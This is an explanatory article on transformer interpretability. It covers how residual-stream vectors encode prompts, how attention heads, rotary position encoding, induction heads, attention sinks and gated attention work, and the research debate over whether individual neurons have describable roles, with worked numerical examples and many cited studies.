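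A vector can also represent a model's uncertainty as a point in a geometric shape. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) cites work by Shai and colleagues on how Transformers represent "belief states" in the residual stream. A belief state assigns a probability to each possible hidden state of the process that produces the text. These probabilities add up to 1, so with three possible hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle and takes two directions to describe.

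These results rule out a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature has a single direction. A weaker version, that some features do, is almost impossible to disprove. Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing one feature at a time, in a specified model, layer and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family".

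### Does the vector preserve the whole prompt?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost certainly produce different final vectors at the last position. A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. The result holds even though several steps in a Transformer discard information. Normalisation, for example, turns (1, 2) and (2, 4) into the same vector.

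The proof assumes that the weights start at random values from a continuous range, that training takes a finite number of ordinary gradient steps, and that every component is real-analytic, a kind of smooth function. The squared distance between two different prompts' final vectors is then also a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so small that random weights have zero probability of landing in it. For any two different prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues describe weights that produce different final vectors, which rules out the first possibility. They also show that a training step can't collapse a whole region of possible weights into such a small set.

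The proof doesn't cover weights that someone has chosen by hand. For instance, if two tokens have identical embeddings, replacing one with the other doesn't change the resulting vector. The proof also doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between vectors, so the vectors for two prompts could in principle be too close for a computer to tell apart.

The researchers therefore tested real models by comparing about 5 billion pairs of prompts, and found no two prompts with the same vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last, far above the threshold of 0.000001 for counting them as the same. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. This produced over 343 billion pairs per model, and again no two vectors matched.

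An algorithm called SipIt recovers the prompt from the vectors at every position in one layer. The causal mask makes this possible, because each vector depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it. SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces the first vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the second position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every 20-token prompt in the test exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. Anyone who stores these vectors is therefore in effect storing the user's text.

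SipIt needs more than the last vector to recover a prompt. The last vector identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies GPT-2, also identifies efficient computation as the difficulty.

### Present but not used

A vector that identifies the prompt also determines everything that could be worked out from the prompt, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, but the model hasn't necessarily worked those things out. The injectivity proof also applies to untrained networks, so their vectors should identify the full list of Othello moves and therefore the position on the board. Yet when Nanda and colleagues trained linear classifiers on an untrained network, the classifiers were right only about 35% of the time. Training put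 the board position into a form that later layers can easily read.

Information that is easy to read from a vector may still not affect the output. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish between forming a representation and using it. Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation only by changing it. When they edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, its moves followed the edited board, which showed that it used the representation. But in Ma and Rui's experiment on rhyming couplets, Llama 3.1 70B made almost no use of the rhyme information at the line break.

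## What does an attention head add to the vector?

An attention head gives a weight to each position up to the current one, takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

### One head, step by step

Let xⱼ be the normalised residual-stream vector at position j, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write out the computation for Llama models. At position i, it has six steps:

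1. Compute a query from the current position, qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, and a key and a value from every position, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ and vⱼ = W_V xⱼ. Each has 128 numbers.
2. Compute a score for each position, sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √128.
3. Apply the causal mask.
4. Turn the scores into weights Aᵢⱼ with a softmax, so that they add up to 1.
5. Take the weighted sum of the values, rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ.
6. Multiply by the output matrix, which expands the 128 numbers to 4,096: hᵢ = W_O rᵢ.

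The division in step 2 keeps the softmax from becoming too extreme. If queries and keys contained random numbers of typical size 1, their dot products would have a typical size of √128, or about 11. A gap of 11 between two scores makes one weight about 60,000 times the other.

In a tiny example head, queries and keys have four numbers each, and the current query's dot products with the keys at three positions are 4, 0 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 0 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. The "transformed value" below is the value after multiplication by the output matrix.

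| Position | Score | Weight | Transformed value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.787 | (1, 0) | (0.787, 0) |
| 2 | 0 | 0.107 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.107) |
| 3 (current) | 0 | 0.107 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The head adds (0.787, 0.107). Positions 2 and 3 have the same weight, but position 3 contributes nothing because its transformed value is zero. A map of attention weights can therefore be misleading. Elhage and colleagues multiply each weight by the length of its value vector before plotting it.

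### Where a head looks and what it copies

The four matrices of a head always act in pairs, so we can multiply each pair out:

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ / √128

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

The query-key matrix W_Qᵀ W_K determines which positions the head attends to, and the value-output matrix W_O W_V determines what it copies from them and in which directions it writes the copy. Software keeps the four matrices separate because this takes much less computation.

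With the weights Aᵢⱼ held fixed, hᵢ is a linear function of the vectors xⱼ. Doubling the first transformed value in the example changes the output from (0.787, 0.107) to (1.574, 0.107). In a real run, changing the vector at position 1 also changes the key there, which can change the weights. If the score falls from 2 to 1, the weights become 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212, and the output is (1.152, 0.212). Elhage and colleagues separate the effect on the values from the effect on the weights by running the model once to record the attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. In a model without MLPs, and ignoring normalisation, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens.

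For any text, the output hᵢ is a combination of the 128 columns of W_O, so it lies in a subspace with at most 128 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. The value also depends on only a small part of xⱼ, because a change to xⱼ at right angles to all 128 rows of W_V leaves the value unchanged. Two heads can write to separate subspaces and barely affect each other, but the residual stream has room for only 32 non-overlapping subspaces of 128 dimensions, far fewer than the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

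Elhage and colleagues used the two matrices to read the behaviour of a model with one layer and no MLPs directly from its weights. They combined each matrix with the embedding and unembedding to get tables with an entry for every pair of tokens. Ten of the model's 12 heads mainly copied, raising the probability of whatever token they attended to. With the tables, they could also explain some of the model's odd mistakes. If one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in", because the current token affects how much the head copies from "keep" but not what it copies.

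### How position enters

Apart from the mask, none of these steps depends on word order. In the first layer, swapping two earlier tokens would swap their weights and leave the sum the same. Llama and most other recent models fix this with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys before the dot product.

The method splits the 128 numbers into 64 pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position m, it turns the arrow by m times a fixed angle. The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them, so the positions affect the score only through the distance between them. For example, if the fixed angle is 30 degrees and the query and key both start as (1, 0), a query at position 5 turns by 150 degrees and a key at position 3 turns by 90 degrees, so their dot product is cos 60° = 0.5. At positions 105 and 103, the angle between them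 is again 60 degrees, so the dot product is the same.

Each pair turns at its own speed, and a number called the base sets the range of speeds. *ArchSpace* (2026), which trains small models built to the designs of well-known ones, uses a base of 500,000 for its OLMo 3 models. In a head with 64 numbers, the fastest pair turns 57 degrees per token, while the slowest takes about 2.1 million tokens to make a full turn. The fast pairs let the head distinguish the previous token from the one before it. Slow pairs hardly turn over a page of text, so the head can use them to match content at almost any distance. The Qwen3.5 design rotates only a quarter of each head's 256 numbers and leaves the rest independent of position.

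Rotation leaves the values unchanged, so it affects how much a head attends to each position but not what it copies from there. The query-key matrix becomes W_Qᵀ R W_K, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two positions.

### Why heads share keys and values

Many models share keys and values between attention heads, mainly to make the KV cache smaller. In multi-query attention, all heads in a layer share one set. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports, dates this method to 2019. Grouped-query attention, which Llama 3.1 uses, followed in 2023. Raschka notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that it has since largely replaced separate keys and values for each head, although the OLMo 3 models in *ArchSpace* still have separate ones.

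Each head in a group has its own query matrix and its own part of the output matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B, the four heads in a group can therefore attend to different positions and write in different directions, but they all read the same 128 numbers from a given position. Qwen2-0.5B has only two sets of keys and values for its 14 heads, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026). Editing one value vector in that model therefore changes what seven heads copy.

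Sharing keys and values between heads makes the model only slightly less accurate. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 15 billion weights and 32 heads per layer. Increasing the number of sets of keys and values from four to eight lowered perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss) from 6.026 to 5.979, and part of that gain may come from the 50 million weights this added.

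### How two heads work together

A head in a later layer reads a residual stream that already contains the outputs of earlier heads, so its queries, keys and values can all depend on those outputs. Elhage and colleagues found that in small two-layer models without MLPs, this dependence mainly gives rise to induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before.

Suppose a text introduces "Marlow Finch", and the name "Marlow" comes up again later. Treating each name as one token, two heads can predict "Finch":

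1. At "Finch", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and adds a vector that marks this position as coming after "Marlow".
2. At the second "Marlow", the induction head computes a query that matches this mark. The key at "Finch" contains the mark, so "Finch" gets most of the weight.
3. The value-output matrix copies the identity of "Finch" into the stream at the second "Marlow", which raises the logit of "Finch".

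The part of the score that comes from the mark is

xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) (W_O W_V)′ xⱼ₋₁ / √128,

where the prime marks the matrices of the first-layer head. It compares the current token with the token before position j. A model with one attention layer can't do this, because its keys contain no information about neighbouring tokens. It can only learn from training which tokens are likely to follow which, and copy earlier tokens that seem to fit.

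To test this account, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics don't help predict random tokens, but the induction heads still attended to the right tokens. The weights also fit the account. The induction heads' query-key matrices favoured matches between identical tokens, and their value-output matrices copied the attended token.

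### How much do induction heads explain?

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads are the main source of in-context learning, measured by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. It improved sharply during a short period early in training, when the induction heads formed. Removing heads gave causal evidence for the proposal in small models without MLPs, but the evidence for larger models was mostly correlational.

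A standard test for induction heads, described in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), uses a prompt of 1,000 common tokens repeated once. A head's induction score is the average attention weight that each token in the second copy gives to the token that followed its first occurrence. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), each of eight small open models had a head scoring at least 0.869, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Setting the top head's output to zero made the models worse at completing copied sequences. Removing the MLP in the same layer hurt performance at least as much, so the heads are necessary for the task but are not the only important part.

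*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all induction heads from models that had to learn the pattern in artificial token sequences. Performance fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. A model with 3 billion stayed above chance but became much worse, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise found that a few induction heads accounted for most of the model's ability to recognise patterns, although the model could partly make up for their loss when the repetition was in meaning.

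In-context learning can also mean working out a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as pairs of opposites. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate. In all three models it tested, removing function-vector heads hurt learning from examples more than removing induction heads did. Removing induction heads did more damage to the improvement from early to late tokens, and the damage grew with the length of the text. Yin and Steinhardt had reported the same split in 2025. Induction heads therefore explain much of the improvement across tokens that Olsson and colleagues measured in 2022, but less of the ability to learn a task from examples.

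### Why heads attend to the first token

When an induction head finds no earlier match, it puts its weight on the first token and adds almost nothing to the vector. Many other heads do the same for most of a text, and researchers call a token that attracts this much weight an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads that give the first token more than 80% of their weight on average. These make up 46% of all heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Models can depend on these sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes an experiment in which a model broke down when the software dropped the first few tokens from its KV cache.

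One explanation is that the softmax weights must add up to 1 even when a head has nothing useful to copy. If the head then gives the first of 100 tokens a score of 8 and the others 0, the first token gets 97% of the weight. If that token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that fits this explanation. It responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token, whose value vector is the shortest in their example.

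*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. In the task studied, a head must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors at one trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model gave ordinary tokens some weight at the other positions, it would have to shrink their values to nearly zero to output zero there, and then it couldn't produce their average at the trigger. At those positions, it must therefore put almost all the weight on the first token, which has no content in this task. With more layers, the proof guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position. If ReLU replaces the softmax, so that the weights no longer have to add up to 1, a head can solve the task without a sink.

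A sink can also partly reduce what a head adds to the vector. In the example with 100 tokens, lowering the first token's score from 8 to 5 raises the other tokens' share of the weight from 3% to 40%. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this rescaling as the main purpose of sinks.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each layer of attention blends the vectors at different positions, and too much blending would make them alike. When the researchers changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the activations without the special first token. This test is hard to interpret, because a model trained with that token may malfunction without it. In one of their own small models, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

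Over-mixing should get worse with longer texts, and Barbero and colleagues did find almost no sinks in small models trained on texts of 128 tokens and many in models trained on longer ones. But in models with 7 billion weights, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the share of heads with a sink rose only from 42% at a maximum length of 256 tokens to 46% at 4,096. The share fell to 13% when they trained only on predictions after position 1,024, and to about 1% when they started at position 2,048. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words by drawing weight away from distant ones. The two groups' models differ greatly in size and training, which may explain the conflict.

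The causal mask helps explain why sinks form on the first token. Every later position can attend to the first token, while it can attend only to itself, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out. Its vector therefore never depends on the rest of the text. In many models, this vector also develops massive activations, which make it nearly constant after normalisation, so the token's key hardly changes between texts and many queries can match it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed that a model doesn't need these extreme values to form a sink. When they added an extra normalisation step, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink barely changed.

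An attention sink may not always mean that a head is idle. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found that some sinks in image models have values of ordinary length. These sinks add much the same vector at many positions, so they broadcast information instead of suppressing it. Softmax also may not be the only cause of sinks. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar concentration on the first token in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no softmax attention, though the comparison is indirect because the attention weights had to be reconstructed from the model's other computations.

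### Gated attention

If a sink is a way to turn a head down, a model with a direct control for this should need sinks less. Gated attention adds such a control between the weighted sum and the output matrix:

hᵢ = W_O (gᵢ ⊙ rᵢ), with gᵢ = sigmoid(W_G xᵢ)

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. In the simplest version, gᵢ is a single number per head. A gate of 0.05 would scale the head's output to 5% of its size whatever the attention weights are, so the output in the worked example would shrink from (0.787, 0.107) to (0.039, 0.005).

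Qiu, Wang and colleagues compared several gates in their model with 15 billion weights.

| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One per number in each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The most informative row is the last, where a gate that can't close leaves the sink almost intact, as we would expect if heads use sinks to switch themselves off. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same pattern: one gate per head cut the share of heads with a sink from 46% to 6%, while gates that ignored the input left it above 40%. The gating evidence therefore favours the idle-head and rescaling explanations, but it doesn't rule out over-mixing, because a closed gate also stops a head from mixing.

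Gates have benefits besides removing sinks, since even the gate that couldn't close improved perplexity. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the non-linear step that the gate puts between the value and output matrices. They also tested smaller models on long texts. Models with and without gates scored about the same at 32,000 tokens, the length they were trained on. After they extended the models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on the RULER benchmark and the ordinary one scored 31.7.

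OpenAI's GPT-OSS models use another remedy, a learned term in the softmax that takes up weight without contributing a value. If three tokens have scores of 0 and this term has a score of 4, each token gets a weight of only 0.017. According to Qiu, Huang and colleagues, the real tokens in GPT-OSS no longer act as sinks.

Alibaba's recent Qwen models use gated attention in only some layers. *TokenGate* (2026) describes Qwen3.5-2B, which has gated attention in six of its 24 layers. The other 18 are Gated DeltaNet layers, which compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size and have no attention weights. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 16 gated attention layers and 48 DeltaNet layers for Qwen3.8-27B. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a 32-layer model with gates in the 27 layers that attend to only the latest 128 tokens. The other five layers can attend to the first token of a long text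 and have no gates.

A gated head's output still lies in the subspace set by W_O, but it is a linear function of the earlier vectors only if the gates are held fixed along with the attention weights. With a separate gate for each number, the value-output matrix also changes from token to token, so the head's weights alone are not enough to determine what it copies. The DeltaNet layers have no map of attention weights to inspect. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, point out that such layers no longer keep earlier tokens as separate entries that a model can look up.

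## What does a neuron add to the vector, and can its role be described?

A neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. The text determines only the multiple's size and sign.

### A gated neuron, step by step

In Llama 3.1 and most other recent models, each neuron has three vectors of weights, all as long as the residual-stream vector. With x for the normalised vector at one position, the computation has four steps:

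1. Take a dot product to get the gate: g = w_gate · x.
2. Take another to get the multiplier: u = w_up · x.
3. Compute the activation: a = SiLU(g) × u.
4. Add a × w_down to the residual stream.

SiLU multiplies a number by its sigmoid, so a large positive gate stays almost unchanged and a very negative one becomes nearly zero. An MLP built from such neurons is called a SwiGLU layer.

For example, let x be (1, 2), w_gate (0, 1), w_up (1.5, 0) and w_down (0.5, −1). The gate is 2 and the multiplier is 1.5. The sigmoid of 2 is 0.88, so SiLU(2) is 1.76 and the activation is 1.76 × 1.5 = 2.64. The neuron adds 2.64 × (0.5, −1), or (1.32, −2.64). If the first entry of x were −1, the multiplier would be −1.5 and the neuron would add the opposite vector, (−1.32, 2.64).

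| Gate | SiLU of the gate | Multiplier | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.5 | 2.64 |
| 2 | 1.76 | −1.5 | −2.64 |
| −2 | −0.24 | 1.5 | −0.36 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −1.5 | 0.36 |

SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so a neuron with a negative gate usually adds little. A neuron with a positive gate can add a large amount in either of two opposite directions. Researchers call the positive and negative activations the neuron's two poles, and quite different texts can produce each one. Many older models used a single dot product followed by a function such as ReLU, so their neurons had a strong effect in only one direction.

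In Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights. Together, the neurons have about 5.6 billion weights, or 70% of the model's total.

Step 3 treats each neuron separately, so the list of activations has preferred coordinates, unlike the residual stream. This gives researchers a reason to look at single neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that any has a meaning a person would recognise.

### Neurons as a memory

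*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2021) proposes that a neuron's input weights act as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector acts as a value that raises the logits of tokens likely to follow that pattern. Keys in lower layers tended to match surface patterns such as particular words, while keys in upper layers tended to match topics. In a gated neuron, w_gate and w_up together act as the key.

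Attention heads also have keys and values, but they compute them from the prompt, so attention roughly retrieves information from the text. A neuron's key and value are weights, which are the same for every prompt, so a neuron roughly retrieves something the model learned during training.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact rather than the fact itself. In our question about Massachusetts, for example, one neuron might raise the logits of all places in Massachusetts, and another might raise those of all state capitals. "Boston" is the only token that gains from both, although neither neuron stores the fact that Boston is the capital of Massachusetts.

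### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many large models split each MLP into smaller MLPs, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. In such a layer, called a mixture of experts, a router scores every expert by taking a dot product with x. The layer runs the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, with weights that depend on the scores. Some models also have a shared expert that runs for every token.

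Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the layer runs the two with the highest scores. In one common design, a softmax over those two scores gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the neuron from the worked example is in the first expert, it adds 1.93 times its output vector instead of 2.64 times. The model doesn't compute the neurons in the other two experts.

A neuron in an expert therefore has a strong effect only if the router chooses its expert and its own gate opens. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token together contain 4,096 neurons.

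### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

Researchers kept finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it would be convenient if every neuron in an image classifier instead responded to one visual feature, such as the colour red. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the most famous polysemantic neuron, which was in an image model and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model that early researchers studied most, almost no neurons were easy to interpret.

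Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret in two 2023 results that Cammarata cites. At Anthropic, a rater scored how interpretable each neuron in a one-layer model was, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, a project that Cammarata had started used a language model to describe neurons, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

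Shone and Dunlap list two further reasons. Models seemed to represent a concept differently from layer to layer, which would make it hard to compare neurons in different layers. And some computations, such as recalling a fact, seemed to involve many neurons at once.

Superposition is one possible cause of the polysemanticity that researchers observe. If a model has more features than neurons, it has to use each neuron for several features. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose one feature gives two neurons the activations (1, 1) and another gives them (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, even though there are only as many features as neurons.

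Neurons that respond to several unrelated things looked like a poor starting point for interpreting a model, whatever the cause, so much of the field turned to features learned by sparse autoencoders and similar tools.

### A circuit of about 200 neurons

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues directly compared neurons with these learned features in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that the two performed about equally well. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on choosing between singular and plural verbs. For example, the next word should be "like" after "The athlete that the managers" and "likes" after "The athlete that the manager". They used 300 such pairs for each type of sentence to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the gap between the two verbs' logits. Then they kept the neurons with the highest estimated contributions, set all others to their average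 activation, and measured how much of the gap remained on 40 new pairs.

About 200 neurons preserved nearly the whole gap. Setting just those neurons to their averages instead almost eliminated it. Each neuron is counted separately at each position, so 200 is a tiny fraction of the candidates. The same number of sparse autoencoder features did about as well.

Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features, and Arora and colleagues trace this to two choices. The first was to use the coordinates of the MLP's output, the 4,096 numbers produced by summing the neurons' contributions, instead of the neuron activations. This made circuits about 100 times larger. Since the residual stream has no preferred coordinates, there was little reason to expect the output's coordinates to be useful units.

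The other choice was how to score neurons. The usual method estimates each neuron's effect by averaging over several partial changes, which is noisy in deep networks. The researchers used RelP, which treats the sigmoids, attention weights and normalisation factors from the actual run as constants and gets every score from a single backward pass. RelP also splits credit between the gate and the multiplier. In the worked example, either one accounts for the full activation of 2.64 if the other is held fixed, so RelP halves both amounts to make the total credit 2.64 instead of 5.28.

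The researchers also used Llama to repeat an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku identified Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found small sets of neurons for the separate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the answer by changing those neurons.

However, a 200-neuron circuit explains only one contrast. The neurons held at their average activations still contribute what is common to every sentence in the dataset, which may include making the next word a verb.

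### Do most neurons have one main job?

Cammarata reported that, in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main role, often with small offshoots. About 7% had two related roles, and about 2–4% were not yet understood. The essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3.

It also offers a different explanation for neurons that seem polysemantic. During training, a neuron may begin to detect things related to those it already detects, a process Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the trained neuron might think it detected unrelated things.

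Cammarata retrained the image model InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions responded to broader categories. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. This suggests that superposition was not the main cause of polysemanticity, because if it were, shrinking the network should have made each neuron respond to more unrelated things.

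Cammarata also reinterprets an early example that helped persuade the field. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. They took this to mean the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

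The essay is, by its own description, informal and a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper co-written by Cammarata, tests parts of it in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

They first tested how many neurons matter for each token. In every layer, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

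Tigges and colleagues then looked at what each neuron does in these strong activations. They traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later ones used its output, then grouped cases by the similarity of these connections rather than by whether the texts seemed related. They called these groups modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that was far more important than the rest, though they also report some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

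### Testing the descriptions

If a neuron has a describable role, someone who has read the description should be able to predict its activations. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested these in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire (become strongly active) in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
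- A model estimated the neuron's activation token by token in passages where it was strongly active. Using these estimates in place of the neuron's real activations undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing it.
- Using the descriptions, a model wrote texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure comes from an easy comparison, against random text. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, a description such as "American states" would still separate most Colorado passages from random ones, because few random passages are about any state. The token-by-token test is stricter because it depends on when and how strongly the neuron activates, and in that test the descriptions missed about a quarter of the effect. It is also hard to write new texts that drive a neuron to record levels using a description that only fits old examples.

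Neurons may also be easier to explain on ordinary texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the researchers used and whether the results would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations, so the post proposes checking whether an explanation of a neuron predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

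### One output for unrelated inputs

Early researchers mostly studied which texts activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap instead studied what each neuron contributes to the output, using the Jacobian lens, a method that translates a vector inside the model into scores over the vocabulary. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

One of their examples is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It is active in two prompts with little in common, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John, and in both prompts the neuron raises the score of "John". An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it contributes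 "John" by adding the opposite of its output vector, as in the second row of the table above.

The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its output appears to serve a single purpose. This may be fairly common, because a neuron can only add multiples of one fixed vector. For example, a neuron that raises the logit of a frequent word could be useful in many otherwise unrelated contexts.

The 1% figure counts cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time. It isn't the share of polysemantic neurons, because it leaves out a neuron that adds one concept in one text and a different one in another.

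The researchers also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. This weakens the objection that neurons in different layers can't be compared. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

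### What counts as one job?

The 1.7% from 2023 and the 90% from 2026 measure different things, because the models and tools differ and the newer figure counts the two poles of a neuron separately. The percentage also depends on whether weak activations are included. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. Including the weak activations makes the neuron's role broader, though the things it responds to are still related. The percentage depends too on whether equivalent idioms in two languages count as one thing.

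Disagreements over such cases are about definitions. Two researchers could know every text that activates the Titanic neuron and everything the neuron adds to the stream, and still disagree over whether it has one job or three. Tigges and colleagues note that whether a neuron counts as monosemantic (having one meaning) can depend on what one considers a single concept. This is partly why they group activations by their connections to other neurons, but they still have to choose how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one group.

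The disagreement over labels reflects a factual disagreement about why a neuron's jobs go together. If networks put unrelated features into the same neuron because the features rarely interfere, we can infer almost nothing about a neuron's other jobs from knowing one. If neurons expand from one job into related ones, as Cammarata believes, the jobs should be related more often than chance, and we should be able to trace their history in earlier copies of the model saved during training. Researchers could test whether the jobs are related by giving raters a neuron's main job and asking them to pick its minor jobs from a list that also contains other neurons' jobs.

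The 90% estimate still needs such a check. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) first tested something easier to count, and announced a labelling study to test the estimate.

### How many neurons does a token need?

inneratom-ai took the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed budget and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within it. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion weights. Seventeen were dense, meaning that they run the whole MLP for every token, and six used mixtures of experts.

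Larger dense models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about 20 times as many.

| Family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
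| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
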